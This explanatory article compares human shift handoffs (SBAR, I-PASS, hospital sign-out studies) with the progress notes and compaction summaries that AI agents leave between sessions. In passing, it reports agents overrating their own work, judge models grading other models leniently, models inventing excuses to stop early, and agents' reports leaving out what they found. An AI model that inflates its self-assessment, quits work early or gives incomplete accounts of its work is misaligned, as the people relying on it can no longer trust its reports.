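# Human shift handoffs, lab notebooks and engineering logs as precedents for AI agents' notes

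## Why agents write notes, and what human handoffs have to do with it

A handoff ("handover" in British texts) is the point at which unfinished work passes from one worker to the next. Nurses hand over their patients when the shift changes, ship's officers hand over the watch, and control-room operators hand over a running plant. The worker who stops (the writer) usually leaves some written record for the worker who continues (the successor). Researchers have studied for decades what such records omit and how people misread them.

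Software engineers have lately run into the same problem with AI agents. An agent can work on a task for days, but it works in separate sessions, and it may start each one with nothing to rely on except what it finds in writing.

### Why a long task outlives a session

An AI agent is a language model that a program, which engineers call a harness, runs in a loop. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the harness carries it out and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and requests the next action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a loop for its agents that runs until the model stops on its own, unless someone sets a limit.

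The context window is the limited amount of text that a language model can consider at one time. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are mostly a little shorter than a word. The instructions, the files the agent opens, the test results and the model's own written reasoning all count towards the limit. The newest Claude models have room for a million tokens, enough for several long novels, but an agent that reads code and test output all day can fill that. In *Long-running Agents*, the engineer Addy Osmani does not expect a 24-hour run to fit into any window that developers now plan.

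Performance also drops well before the context window is full. In tests that bury one fact in a long text, models recall the fact less accurately as the text grows. Engineers call this context rot, and Anthropic reports it for all models, though some decline more gradually than others. One developer (slhck.info, 2026) was surprised by how long the newest agents could keep working, but would still not give a whole project to one session.

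Engineers have two main ways of dealing with a context window that fills up. In compaction, the model summarises the earlier part of its history and continues from the shortened version. In a context reset, the harness clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a structured document describing the state of the work and the next steps. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because it tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its limit. Engineers nicknamed this "context anxiety", and compaction alone did not fix it. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so the engineer on the project dropped the resets and ran the build as one continuous session with compaction.

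Compaction is effectively a handoff, because the model writes a summary and then continues from it without the text it replaced. Handoffs may therefore not have been just a passing need of weaker models. It also makes sense to define a session as one stretch of an agent's work within a single context window, so that each compaction ends one session and begins another. Anthropic uses the word differently. *Building always-on agents* (2026) calls a stretch of work a "run" and uses "session" for the transcript of messages and actions in which the run takes place. In *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026), the session is a permanent log of everything that happened.

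Sessions end for reasons other than a full context window. The always-on agents that Anthropic describes are asleep most of the time. An event such as a scheduled task wakes them, and they do the work, save some information and go back to sleep. Sessions can also end because computer time runs out. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) gives a sample script that books a shared research computer for 48 hours, and advises agents to save their work often in case the allocation ends mid-session. The same post mentions a C compiler that Claude built over roughly 2,000 sessions.

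*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested five strategies for managing an agent's history, with four models and four context window sizes. Good management helped more as the window shrank, mostly by keeping the agent from running out of room. Careful notes may therefore help little on a task that fits comfortably into one window.

### Engineers working in shifts

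The comparison with human shift work comes from Anthropic's post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published on 26 November 2025. It describes an imaginary software project whose engineers work in shifts, where each arrives "with no memory of what happened on the previous shift".

The company had given Opus 4.5 short requests, such as to build a copy of Anthropic's chat site, and let it work through many context windows. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once, run out of context in the middle of a feature, and leave that feature half-built and undocumented. The next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, a new session would see the existing features and conclude that the job was finished.

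The remedy was to have each session prepare for the next. The first session writes a start-up script, a progress file called claude-progress.txt, and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. It also makes the first entry in git, which stores successive versions of the code. Each later session reads these files to see where the work stands, makes some incremental progress, and leaves the code in good order with a written update. The developer was observing its own product, and it took inspiration from what good software engineers do every day, which is quite different from the hospital research on handoffs.

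The comparison with human shifts understates how little an agent starts with. An engineer coming on shift has missed the last eight hours, but she remembers her own shifts last week and knows the layout of the code and which colleague leaves work unfinished. An agent starting a new session remembers no earlier sessions, including its own.

Even so, people and agents seem to lose some of the same information. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites case studies of firms that had no handover sheet. The chief executive of one complained that employees "keep solving the problems over and over again during shifts". Mishra-Sharma similarly warns that unless an agent's progress file lists failed approaches, later sessions will try them again.

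### Notes, logs and raw records

Mishra-Sharma had Claude write cosmology software over a few days, and describes Claude's progress file as "a sort of lab notes". He suggests that a good one records the current status, completed tasks, failed approaches and why they failed, tables of accuracy at key points, and known limitations.

For an invented example, suppose that an agent is moving a library's catalogue into a new database. At the end of a session it might leave this:

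> As of session 7, 41 of 60 import tests pass. Titles and authors work. The standard date reader fails on records from before 1970, which give only a year. Don't go back to it. Use dates.py. Branch 3 lists 212 titles twice. These may be real second copies, so I haven't deleted any. Loan history is next.

This is a handoff note, a short account of the state of the work, written for the successor at the moment of stopping. A running log is a dated record of events, which the worker enters one by one while the work is going on. A log of the same afternoon might read:

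> 14:05 Ran import on 500 records. 38 fail on the date.
>
> 14:20 All 38 are from before 1970 and give only a year. Wrote dates.py.
>
> 14:50 Import runs without errors.
>
> 15:30 Branch 3: 212 titles appear twice. Compared ten pairs. Nine have different barcodes and one pair is identical.

A successor who reads the note knows at once what to do next, which isn't in the log. But the log has the evidence behind the note's remark about second copies. Nine pairs in ten were real copies and one was a true duplicate, so neither "delete them" nor "keep them all" is right. Someone who has only the note must check again or guess. Many agents' progress files mix notes and logs, because each session adds its closing note below the last one and the file becomes a log.

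The raw record of everything the worker observed and did lies behind both. Agents can keep this record easily. The service in *Scaling Managed Agents* stores every event outside the context window, and the agent can fetch any part of that history, such as the events that led up to a particular action. Anthropic built it this way because summarising requires irreversible choices about what to keep, and it is hard to know in advance which details later work will need. It is less clear whether agents use such a store. When Wang let models recover material that the harness had cut from their context, they rarely did so, and their accuracy did not improve. Those were coding benchmarks, and an agent might have more reason to look back during a project of several weeks.

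Human workplaces seldom have a raw record that covers everything. Bishop and colleagues describe two partial accounts. Instruments and computer systems produce exact, timestamped records, but only of what somebody set them up to capture. The outgoing worker can report intentions, strategy and likely next steps, but may forget things or get them wrong. The researchers compared these accounts on 13 half-finished tasks from a controlled experiment, in which people worked under time pressure and interruption and then wrote a report. Reports that merged the two accounts preserved more useful information about the state of the task than either account alone. This result is an estimate from the content of the reports, since nobody took over the tasks.

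The split is less sharp for agents. The raw record covers every command and result, and the newer Claude models also keep their earlier written reasoning in the history by default, so the record includes some of the intent.

### What passes from writer to successor

A handoff passes on information, responsibility, and an understanding of the situation. These can come apart.

Information is the easiest to picture: 41 tests pass, the patient had her tablets at noon.

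Bishop and colleagues define handover as the transfer of responsibility for an ongoing task. On a ward, the incoming doctor becomes responsible for the patient at a specific moment. An agent cannot be responsible in that sense, and the people who run it are as accountable after the handoff as before. Sessions do pass on the job of acting next, and this can go wrong when two runs take the job or when none does. Anthropic warns that two events reaching an always-on agent at the same moment can start competing runs, and recommends one inbox from which a single worker picks up the events. In the November experiments, a session mistook a partly built application for a complete one, which left the remaining work without an owner.

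Understanding is the hardest part to write down. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, the fact is that a door is locked, the meaning is that it blocks the way to the current goal, and the projection is that the successor will soon need a particular key. A note can get every fact right and still leave the successor to work out what the facts mean and what will happen next.

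How much a note must spell out depends on who reads it. Hospital formats such as SBAR include an interpretation of the patient's state, while some air traffic control checklists list only facts, such as the runway in use, and the incoming controller is expected to know what they imply.

### Human and agent successors

Human notes can be short because the reader already knows so much. A nurse starting a shift has years of experience with similar patients, often on the same ward, and a ship's officer knows how the vessel handles in a following sea without having to read about it. People tire and forget, but a nurse who has gone home can usually answer the phone.

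An agent's successor may be a copy of the model that wrote the note, with the same general knowledge and vocabulary but without what the writer learned on this particular job. It can read a long record much faster than a person could. However, the writer's session has usually ended, so the successor can't clear up misunderstandings as people do in handoffs, by asking a question or doing a read-back (repeating the message so that the writer can correct it).

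Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Agents do not get sleepy, but context rot makes them worse as a session goes on, and Mishra-Sharma has seen models make excuses to stop early, even saying that it is getting late and suggesting they continue tomorrow. Handing off to the same model is not purely an advantage either. Anthropic found that agents reliably overrate their own work, and that a separate agent acting as judge also starts out lenient, because it too is a language model and tends to be generous to language models' output. A successor may be just as lenient toward its predecessor's note, though this is an inference from how agents grade work, not from how they read notes.

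A harness could also, in principle, reopen a copy of the agent that wrote the notes and ask it a question, an option no shift worker has. Anthropic's developer tools let a user resume an old session as long as its file still exists, or fork it, which starts a new session with a copy of the old one's history. The reopened agent would have the same crowded context window as the writer, so this wouldn't work for finishing a long task, but it might answer a single question.

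### Four verdicts on the human evidence

With differences like these, findings about nurses and ships' officers cannot simply carry over to agents, and it would be wasteful to ignore them. Set beside the experiments with agents, each human finding gets one of four verdicts:

- Measured in agents too. Somebody has run an experiment on agents, or counted cases, and the result points the same way as it does for people.
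- Measured and different. Somebody has done the same kind of work, and agents behave otherwise.
- Untested. The question makes sense for agents, but nobody has published a comparable measurement. Engineers' advice does not count as one, so the warning about repeated dead ends, however sensible, needs an experiment behind it.
- No counterpart. The finding rests on something that agents lack, such as sleepiness at four in the morning or a colleague at the end of a telephone line.

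Conclusions drawn from measuring agents apply to the models tested and may not hold for later ones. Anthropic had added context resets to its harness because Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early. When it ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness, that behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

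## What the writer of a handoff note leaves out

A handoff note is much shorter than the work it describes, so the writer has to leave most things out. This does harm only when the successor needs something the note omits.

A nurse writing a handoff note at the end of her shift picks the points that seem important at that moment, then leaves out whatever she thinks her colleague already knows. When she rereads the note, it looks complete to her because her memory fills in what is missing. Her colleague can't see the gap either, because a note that leaves out a patient's allergy looks the same as a note about a patient who has none.

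### Choosing before anyone has asked

The writer has to choose what to include without knowing what the successor will need. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) isolates this problem. One language model held a service manual with a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and another had a single code and needed the decision for it. With 64 codes, it takes six bits to name the code and one more to answer. If the first model has to write without knowing the code, it must send roughly the whole table, or about 64 bits.

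The messages could hold only 64 tokens. When the model with the manual sent as many entries as would fit, the reader answered correctly in 74 of 100 cases. When the reader sent its error code first, it got all 100 right. Packing the table into a compact code also closed the gap, as long as the whole table fit. Real writers have an easier task because some questions are much more likely than others, but they have to guess which ones.

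Writers of handoff notes often misjudge what the reader needs to know. King, Shambe and Abraham (2023), in *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, interviewed 11 nurses who look after patients following surgery. The nurses said that colleagues sometimes did not understand what to pass on, and that they often received details they found irrelevant or unintelligible. When they handed over patients themselves, they saw little value in some of the questions they were asked.

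Agents that summarise their own history face the same choice. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that what survives depends on what seems salient to the model at that moment. The instructions matter too. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction prompt from Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The prompt covers progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps, and any critical data, but not failed attempts. A model may still include those, but only if it happens to treat them as important context.

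### What hospital doctors found missing

Arora, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Communication failures in patient sign-out and suggestions for improvement*, interviewed 26 interns (first-year resident doctors) at the University of Chicago, who were caring for a total of 82 patients, about the handoffs they had just received. The researchers asked whether anything bad had happened, or almost happened, because a handoff could have been better. The interns described 25 incidents, and 21 more when asked for the worst such event of the past year.

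Interns most often left out an active medical problem. They also left out medications, other treatments and pending tests. One intern took more than six calls in a night about a patient whose blood pressure was frequently over 200. The problem was two days old, but nobody had mentioned it at the handoff. The next day, the patient's regular intern complained that the night intern had handed the patient back without mentioning the blood pressure or the intravenous drug it needed.

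In 21 of the 25 incidents, the intern taking over was unsure what to do. In nearly half, the intern looked for the answer in the chart, at the bedside or from another doctor, and a few repeated tests. Some had to work up a problem that a colleague had already worked up, and felt they were "starting from scratch". In five of the worst events, staff resuscitated a patient who had a do-not-resuscitate order, because the written handoff did not mention it. Other handoffs included the facts but not the reasoning, so a covering intern might see that a patient was not on antibiotics without learning why the day team had decided against them.

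Handoffs can omit even resuscitation status, which would seem hard to forget. *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* (Williams, Sebok-Syer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of trainee doctors at Stanford in which only two thirds of respondents said that handoffs consistently mentioned it for patients who were not to have full resuscitation. The survey dates from 2014, nine years after the Chicago study.

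Interviews catch only the omissions somebody noticed, so they can't show how common omissions are. A simulation can measure this because the researchers know what information the writer had. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) analysed a simulated Friday night shift with 30 internists in Geneva. Each doctor took over four patients, answered calls from a nurse, and then had to hand six patients to a colleague. Three senior doctors had agreed on the essential content of each handoff. On average, participants passed on 51.9% of it, with individual scores ranging from 16% to 68%.

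The doctors in this study left out about half of the essentials on the experts' list, and only 37.2% of what they passed on was on that list. More than half of the handoffs had nothing about what might go wrong overnight. The supervisors had on average 6.5 more years of practice than the residents but scored slightly lower for completeness, 50.6% against 53.3%, a difference that was not significant. The estimate of one half is rough because it depends on three people's judgment of what is essential, and doctors disagree about that. The doctors were also speaking to a colleague under controlled conditions, with six patients to cover, and a real night shift is seldom so orderly.

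Written records also change at a handoff. *Transfers from intensive care unit to hospital ward* (Brown, Parsons Leigh and colleagues, 2018) covers 7,052 doctors' notes on 447 patients who moved from intensive care to a ward in ten Canadian hospitals. For a sample of 32 patients, it compares the problems listed in the last intensive-care note with those in the first ward note. It measures agreement as the number of problems the notes share divided by the number of distinct problems across both, so if each note lists three problems and they share two, the agreement is 50%. Agreement averaged 42% and ranged from 20% to 65% between hospitals. The two notes listed about the same number of problems, so agreement was low because the ward doctors listed different problems, not just fewer.

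Above all, the ward notes lacked an account of what had happened to the patient. One patient's intensive-care note described a complicated stay with several cardiac arrests after a hernia repair, but a ward note on the same patient covered the wound, staple removal and a cardiology follow-up. In both intensive-care and ward notes, doctors recorded starting or stopping a drug but rarely wrote why. One chart mentioned a family meeting about prognosis and goals of care, but no later note described the outcome.

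These were daily progress notes, and the teams may have talked too, so the ward doctors may have known about a problem that is missing from their note. Readers also caused some of the loss, since the intensive-care notes often contained the patient's history but the ward team did not carry it forward.

### Why the writer does not notice

The clearest evidence that writers overrate their handoffs comes from a second Chicago study, *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010). Chang, Arora and colleagues interviewed both sides of handoffs at a children's hospital. They asked the outgoing intern to predict what the incoming one would name as the most important information about each patient, and why it mattered, and then asked the incoming intern.

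They did this for 72 patients. In 60% of cases the most important piece of information had not got across, although the outgoing intern believed it had. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items. Both sides still rated their handoffs highly.

This measure compares two people's lists, so a point could count as lost even if the incoming intern had heard it but ranked it lower. The two doctors would still have had different ideas of what mattered when the next shift began. The interns also had favourable conditions. They talked for 10 to 15 minutes in a room set aside for handoffs, with more experienced doctors supervising, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010).

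Tasks got across 65% of the time and advice about what might happen ("if the fever returns, do this") 69% of the time, but plain facts about the patient got across only 38% of the time. It is clear why a task is in the note, but a fact matters only to someone who sees what it implies. The writer already sees this and can easily assume that the successor will too.

Psychologists call the knowledge that two people share, and know they share, common ground. People often misunderstand each other because they overestimate it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) traces this overestimation to several biases, including the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of reasoning like someone who doesn't know what you know. Under the illusion of transparency, speakers think their intentions are more obvious than they are, so they tell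 the listener too little.

Staff at dialysis clinics see the same patients several times a week for years, which makes it easy to leave familiar details out of a handoff. Fernandes, Araújo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 nurses and nursing technicians at six clinics in Brazil for *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*. Several saw no need to pass everything on. "We already know the patients," one technician said. Another said that what went unsaid was simple and always the same. Most days this is sensible, and it saves time for a nurse with 40 patients. It fails when something familiar changes. One technician described a colleague on the next shift who had not heard that a patient was not receiving heparin, the drug that stops blood from clotting in the dialysis machine. The technician did not explain why the message was not passed on, but a team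 used to things staying the same could easily overlook such an exception.

Familiarity can make people worse at judging what to say. *Closeness communication bias increased egocentrism among friends versus strangers* reports experiments in which people following a friend's directions were more likely than those following a stranger's to reach for an object that only they could see. People who tried to convey a meaning with an ambiguous phrase also overestimated their success more with friends and spouses than with strangers. The researchers think people keep track of a stranger's point of view because they know they must, but relax with someone close.

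An agent often writes for a copy of itself, about as close a reader as it could have, so it could easily leave things unexplained. No one seems to have tested whether agents write less detailed notes for a copy of themselves than for a different model.

### The same gap in agents' reports

Researchers have measured what agents omit, mostly in the reports that agents write for people. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's closing report referred to about one action in eleven. This shows how selective the reports are, but it is little evidence of their quality, because nobody wants a list of every file the agent opened.

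Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closer to the Chicago design. They stopped coding agents at four points in each of 37 tasks and asked them 4,799 questions in all about the state of the work. The agents answered 93.6% correctly, so they had the information. Another model that read only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%. At the end of the 30 tasks that ended in a successful repair, a reader of the reports could still answer only 57% of the questions, while a reader with the full record could answer 92%. One agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, found that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other device but did not mention this in its progress reports.

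More often, the agent had mentioned the matter without giving the details. Two people who examined a sample of the missing information put 55% and 59% of it in this group. One report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program, but nobody could have worked out from it that the agent had written two test scripts with different purposes. Xu and colleagues found that adding bare mentions of missing items to reports made no measurable difference, while adding the supporting evidence raised the reader's score by about 19 points. Checking that a note mentions every topic is therefore a poor test of whether a successor can use it.

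Agents also assume shared knowledge that their readers lack. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had eight models work on research and business projects for a scripted client. They judged 480 of the replies from the client's position and counted 54% as failures. Most of the failed replies cited material the client had never seen, such as a paper known only by the code "R07", or used names the agent had coined. Nearly a quarter of the coined names came from project documents the agent had written in earlier sessions, so private vocabulary in an agent's notes to itself can end up in what it writes for others. The failure rate was highest, at 70%, after three or more rounds of tool use, when there was most to report.

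Telling the agent that its reader had not seen the work barely changed the failure rate, which went from 52% to 50%, well within chance. Listing what the reply had to contain, including a definition of every unfamiliar name, brought it down to 43%. This fits the hospital findings. The Chicago interns also knew that their colleagues had not been on the ward, but a writer can know that a reader lacks context without knowing which facts the reader needs.

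Unlike a client, a successor can usually look inside the agent's workspace, so some omissions do little harm. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction did not meaningfully change the performance of agents with million-token windows, and argues that they can recover much of what they lose by rereading their own files. But on one programming benchmark, the first summary already dropped about one of the three rules against cheating, such as the ban on internet access, and an agent won't find a forgotten rule by rereading its code.

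### What a successor pays to find out again

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measures the extra work, or "handoff debt", that results when one coding agent takes over from another and has to rediscover what the first already knew. KC and Budathoki chose 75 tasks that would take a human engineer between 15 minutes and four hours. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check whether a repair works.

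An agent running Qwen, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, started each task. The researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the program, after its first test result following an edit, and after its first edit following a failed test. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 interruption points in total. At each one the researchers froze the repository, the folder holding the program's code, so that successors could continue from identical files. Each successor also received the original task description and one of four views of the earlier work.

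An invented case shows how the views differ. An agent is repairing a program that books meeting rooms, after a user reported that a booking from 23:00 to 01:00 shows a length of minus 22 hours. The agent edits length.py so that the program adds 24 hours to any negative length. It runs the 15 tests and one fails. The program should reject a booking from 15:00 to 14:00 as a typing mistake, but it now accepts it as a 23-hour booking. The agent changes the line so that the program adds 24 hours only if the result is less than 12 hours. The session ends before the agent reruns the tests.

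A successor with only the repository finds an unexplained 12-hour limit in the code. Nothing in the files shows that the limit was added in response to a failed test. The successor may well delete the limit as a mistake, run the tests, and get the same failure its predecessor did.

The raw trace runs up to the interruption. The successor can find the failed test, its output and both edits in order, but also has to read past every file the first agent opened and every idea it dropped.

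Summary notes are free prose that a model writes from that record. Here they might read:

> The overnight bug comes from subtracting clock times in length.py. Adding 24 hours fixed it but broke another test, so the fix now applies only to short bookings. The next step is to run the tests.

Now the successor knows that the limit is deliberate. It doesn't know which test failed, or that the test was about typing mistakes.

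Structured notes have set fields. A program fills in some from the files and logs, and a model writes the rest:

> Changed source files: length.py
>
> Latest test command: pytest tests/test_length.py
>
> Latest test evidence: 1 failed, 14 passed (test_reject_reversed_times)
>
> Test result since latest change: none
>
> Remaining uncertainty: real overnight bookings of more than 12 hours
>
> Recommended next action: rerun the tests

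From these the successor gets the exact command and the name of the failed test, and it can tell that nobody has tested the newest edit. It also gets a possible problem to check, because the program would now reject a 13-hour booking from 20:00 to 09:00.

KC and Budathoki ran each of the 181 points under all four views. The results below are from the runs where Qwen was also the successor, except for the prompt sizes, which are medians over all the successor models. An event is one action by the agent or one result that comes back to it.

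| View | Size of first prompt (characters) | Median events | Median prompt tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 7,200 | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Raw trace | 87,000 | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| Summary notes | 9,800 | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Structured notes | 10,000 | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |

A note of a few thousand characters nearly halved the number of events, and the raw trace reduced it further. The raw trace made the first prompt about twelve times as long as the repository-only one, but the successor explored less and used half as many tokens overall. The repository-only handoff had the shortest first prompt but used the most tokens.

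The savings are statistically significant. KC and Budathoki paired each run with the repository-only run from the same interruption point and calculated the saving within each pair. The 95% confidence intervals were 42% to 50% fewer events with the raw trace, 28% to 38% with summary notes and 24% to 34% with structured notes. The medians in the table give larger savings of 59%, 46% and 44%, but they compare the middle run of one group with the middle run of another, and these may come from different tasks. The paired figures are therefore the better guide to what a note saves on a given task.

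The gains in solved tasks are less certain. For Qwen, the raw trace added 6.1 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 11.0), summary notes added 5.0 (0.0 to 9.9) and structured notes added 4.4 (−0.6 to 9.4), so the benefit of either kind of note could be zero. The analysis also did not correct for multiple comparisons. Devstral, another open-weight model, gained more as a successor, with 9.4 points from summary notes and 10.5 from structured ones, both clearly above zero. A third model, Gemma, solved almost no more tasks with notes, though it too needed fewer events.

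The overall solved rate also overstates what the successors accomplished, because at 61 of the 181 points the first agent had already repaired the program and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where work remained, the Qwen successor solved 23.6% with the repository alone and between 26.4% and 28.2% with any of the other views. Successors with notes reached an answer sooner, but on unfinished work they seldom solved a problem they would have failed without notes.

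Missing context hurt the successor most after a failed test. With only the repository, the Qwen successor needed a median of 122 events at that stage, against 101 after a first edit and 93 after a first test result. It solved 11 of the 31 failed-test cases, compared with 15 with the raw trace and 14 with either kind of note. After a first edit, it solved between 49% and 52% of cases with each of the four views. At that stage, nearly all there is to know is the code change, which the successor can read in the files. After a failed test, the files contain the second attempt but not the first or the failure that ruled it out. The differences between views there amount to only three or four tasks, but Devstral showed the same pattern more strongly, solving 19.4% with the repository alone and 38.7% with the raw trace or summary notes.

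Notes still left out things that mattered. On one task, only the successor with the raw trace succeeded. On another, structured notes alone were enough, because they named the bug, the relevant test and the doubt about the partial fix. On a third, the structured notes left the state of testing unclear, and the successor using them failed, while those with summary notes or the raw trace succeeded. Prescribed headings can therefore omit a clue that free prose keeps, and three tasks are too few to show whether they reduce omissions overall. KC and Budathoki also saw successors trust a predecessor's mistaken interpretation, which is a risk with any note.

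All the runs used one type of agent software, with open-weight models of 24 to 31 billion parameters that are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Most runs happened once, although the savings held when the researchers repeated 40 interruption points three times each. The savings also don't account for the resources used to write the notes. The conditions for writing were unusually good, because a model wrote each note from a complete event log after a fairly short piece of work. An agent at the end of a crowded context window has much more to choose from and may already have lost track of some of it.

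## Fixed formats: SBAR, I-PASS and templates for agents

Hospitals have tried to make omissions visible with fixed formats, which prescribe a note's headings and their order. The writer has to think about every heading, and an empty one is easy to spot.

The best-known format is SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). Michael Leonard, who led patient safety at the health company Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, developed it with Doug Bonacum and Suzanne Graham. They adapted it from the US Navy, according to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *SBAR* (2023). Bonacum had been a young officer on a nuclear submarine and had to brief the captain after his night shift on dangers that might arise. At Kaiser Permanente, he developed SBAR for conversations between nurses and obstetricians. In *The human factor*, Leonard, Graham and Bonacum (2004) called communication failures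 an extremely common cause of accidental harm to patients.

A nurse who phones a doctor using SBAR starts with the situation, saying who she is, which patient she is calling about and what is wrong. She then gives the background, which is the patient's diagnosis or reason for admission and the relevant history. For the assessment, she gives recent measurements and what she thinks the problem is. She ends with a recommendation about what should happen next and how urgently.

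Junior staff may hesitate to offer a doctor a diagnosis, but SBAR's last two headings, assessment and recommendation, make doing so an expected part of the call. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example in which the caller tells the doctor that a patient probably has air trapped around his lung and needs a chest tube now.

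SBAR works best for one conversation about one problem. Researchers working with junior doctors in children's hospitals later developed I-PASS. These doctors hand over a whole ward at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver.

### One patient in two formats

Suppose that Mr Adler, an invented patient, has a mild fever the day after an operation. At the end of the day shift, his doctor might write this in SBAR:

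> Situation: Mr Adler in bed 12 has had a temperature of 38.1 °C since 17:00.
>
> Background: He is 66 and had a knee replacement yesterday. He is allergic to penicillin.
>
> Assessment: His wound and chest look fine. I think this is the ordinary fever that often follows an operation.
>
> Recommendation: Hold off on antibiotics. Please check his blood count, due at 21:00.

In I-PASS, the same doctor might write:

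> Illness severity: Stable, but keep an eye on him.
>
> Patient summary: Mr Adler, bed 12, is 66 and had a knee replacement yesterday. He has had a temperature of 38.1 °C since 17:00. His wound and chest look fine, so we think it is the ordinary fever after an operation and have not started antibiotics. He is allergic to penicillin.
>
> Action list: Check his blood count at 21:00.
>
> Situation awareness and contingency plans: If he goes above 38.5 °C or his blood pressure drops, take blood cultures, start antibiotics and call the surgeon.
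>
> Synthesis by receiver: (The night doctor repeats the main points aloud.)

The SBAR note leads quickly to one request. The I-PASS note starts with how worried the night doctor should be, which helps someone who has just taken over 20 patients decide whom to see first. It also states when the day team's decision about antibiotics no longer holds. A careful day doctor would include that under "Recommendation" in the SBAR note, but the heading doesn't prompt for it.

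Both notes record the reason for withholding antibiotics, the kind of information that the covering interns in the Chicago interviews often did not get. Neither mentions whether Mr Adler wants to be resuscitated if his heart stops, because neither format has a heading for it.

| What writers leave out | Where it belongs in SBAR | Where it belongs in I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| An active medical problem | Situation | Patient summary |
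| Why the team chose or rejected a treatment | Assessment | Patient summary |
| Pending tests and unfinished jobs | Recommendation | Action list |
| What might go wrong in the next shift | No heading | Situation awareness and contingency plans |
| How ill this patient is compared with the others | No heading | Illness severity |
| Resuscitation status | No heading | No heading |

The contingency heading has the most to add, since the doctors in the Geneva simulation so often skipped this part.

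A heading helps more if the writer has to fill it in. In a 2014 study of I-PASS, researchers counted an action list as present if it said there was nothing to do, and a contingency plan as present if it said the writer expected no problems. The same rule would solve the problem of the missing allergy, because the writer would have to put "Allergies: none known" instead of leaving the reader to guess. The researchers checked the written notes for allergies and resuscitation status as separate items, along with medications and dated test results and vital signs.

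Headings do little to help writers choose what to put under them. "Patient summary" could cover the patient's whole history. The interns in the second Chicago study, who were worst at conveying plain facts, would still have had to guess which facts mattered to a colleague even with these headings.

### The I-PASS studies

The developers of I-PASS first tried a longer mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, on two wards of one children's hospital. They also moved the handoff to a quiet room and merged separate handoffs into one for the whole team. Across 1,255 admissions, medical errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100.

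They then shortened the mnemonic and ran the study that made I-PASS famous, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), which covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital they measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and measured again for six months at the same time of year. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm to patients caused by an error, fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100.

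To count errors, a nurse at each hospital reviewed the ward's records and orders five days a week and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. They agreed only 70% of the time at first and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The study had no comparison hospitals that carried on as before, so errors might have fallen for other reasons, such as a general push for safety. But the hospitals started in three waves, so a single outside event would not explain the pattern. The rate of unpreventable harm also stayed about the same (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), as one would expect if better handoffs caused the drop in errors.

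Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors before the change, hardly changed. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though this could be due to chance. The two hospitals with the highest initial error rates account for about two thirds of the total fall. Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, so more complete handoffs did not always bring fewer errors.

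It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the headings, because the mnemonic was one of seven measures the hospitals received together, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell which mattered most. Residents (doctors in specialist training) attended a two-hour workshop, spent an hour on role play and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors learned to watch handoffs and give feedback, and a campaign with a logo and posters promoted the programme. Handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

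A later study extended the programme to 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, between 2015 and 2017. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) reports that major adverse events related to handoffs fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per person-year, and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3. The share of written handoffs with all five I-PASS elements rose from 10.4% to 73.5%.

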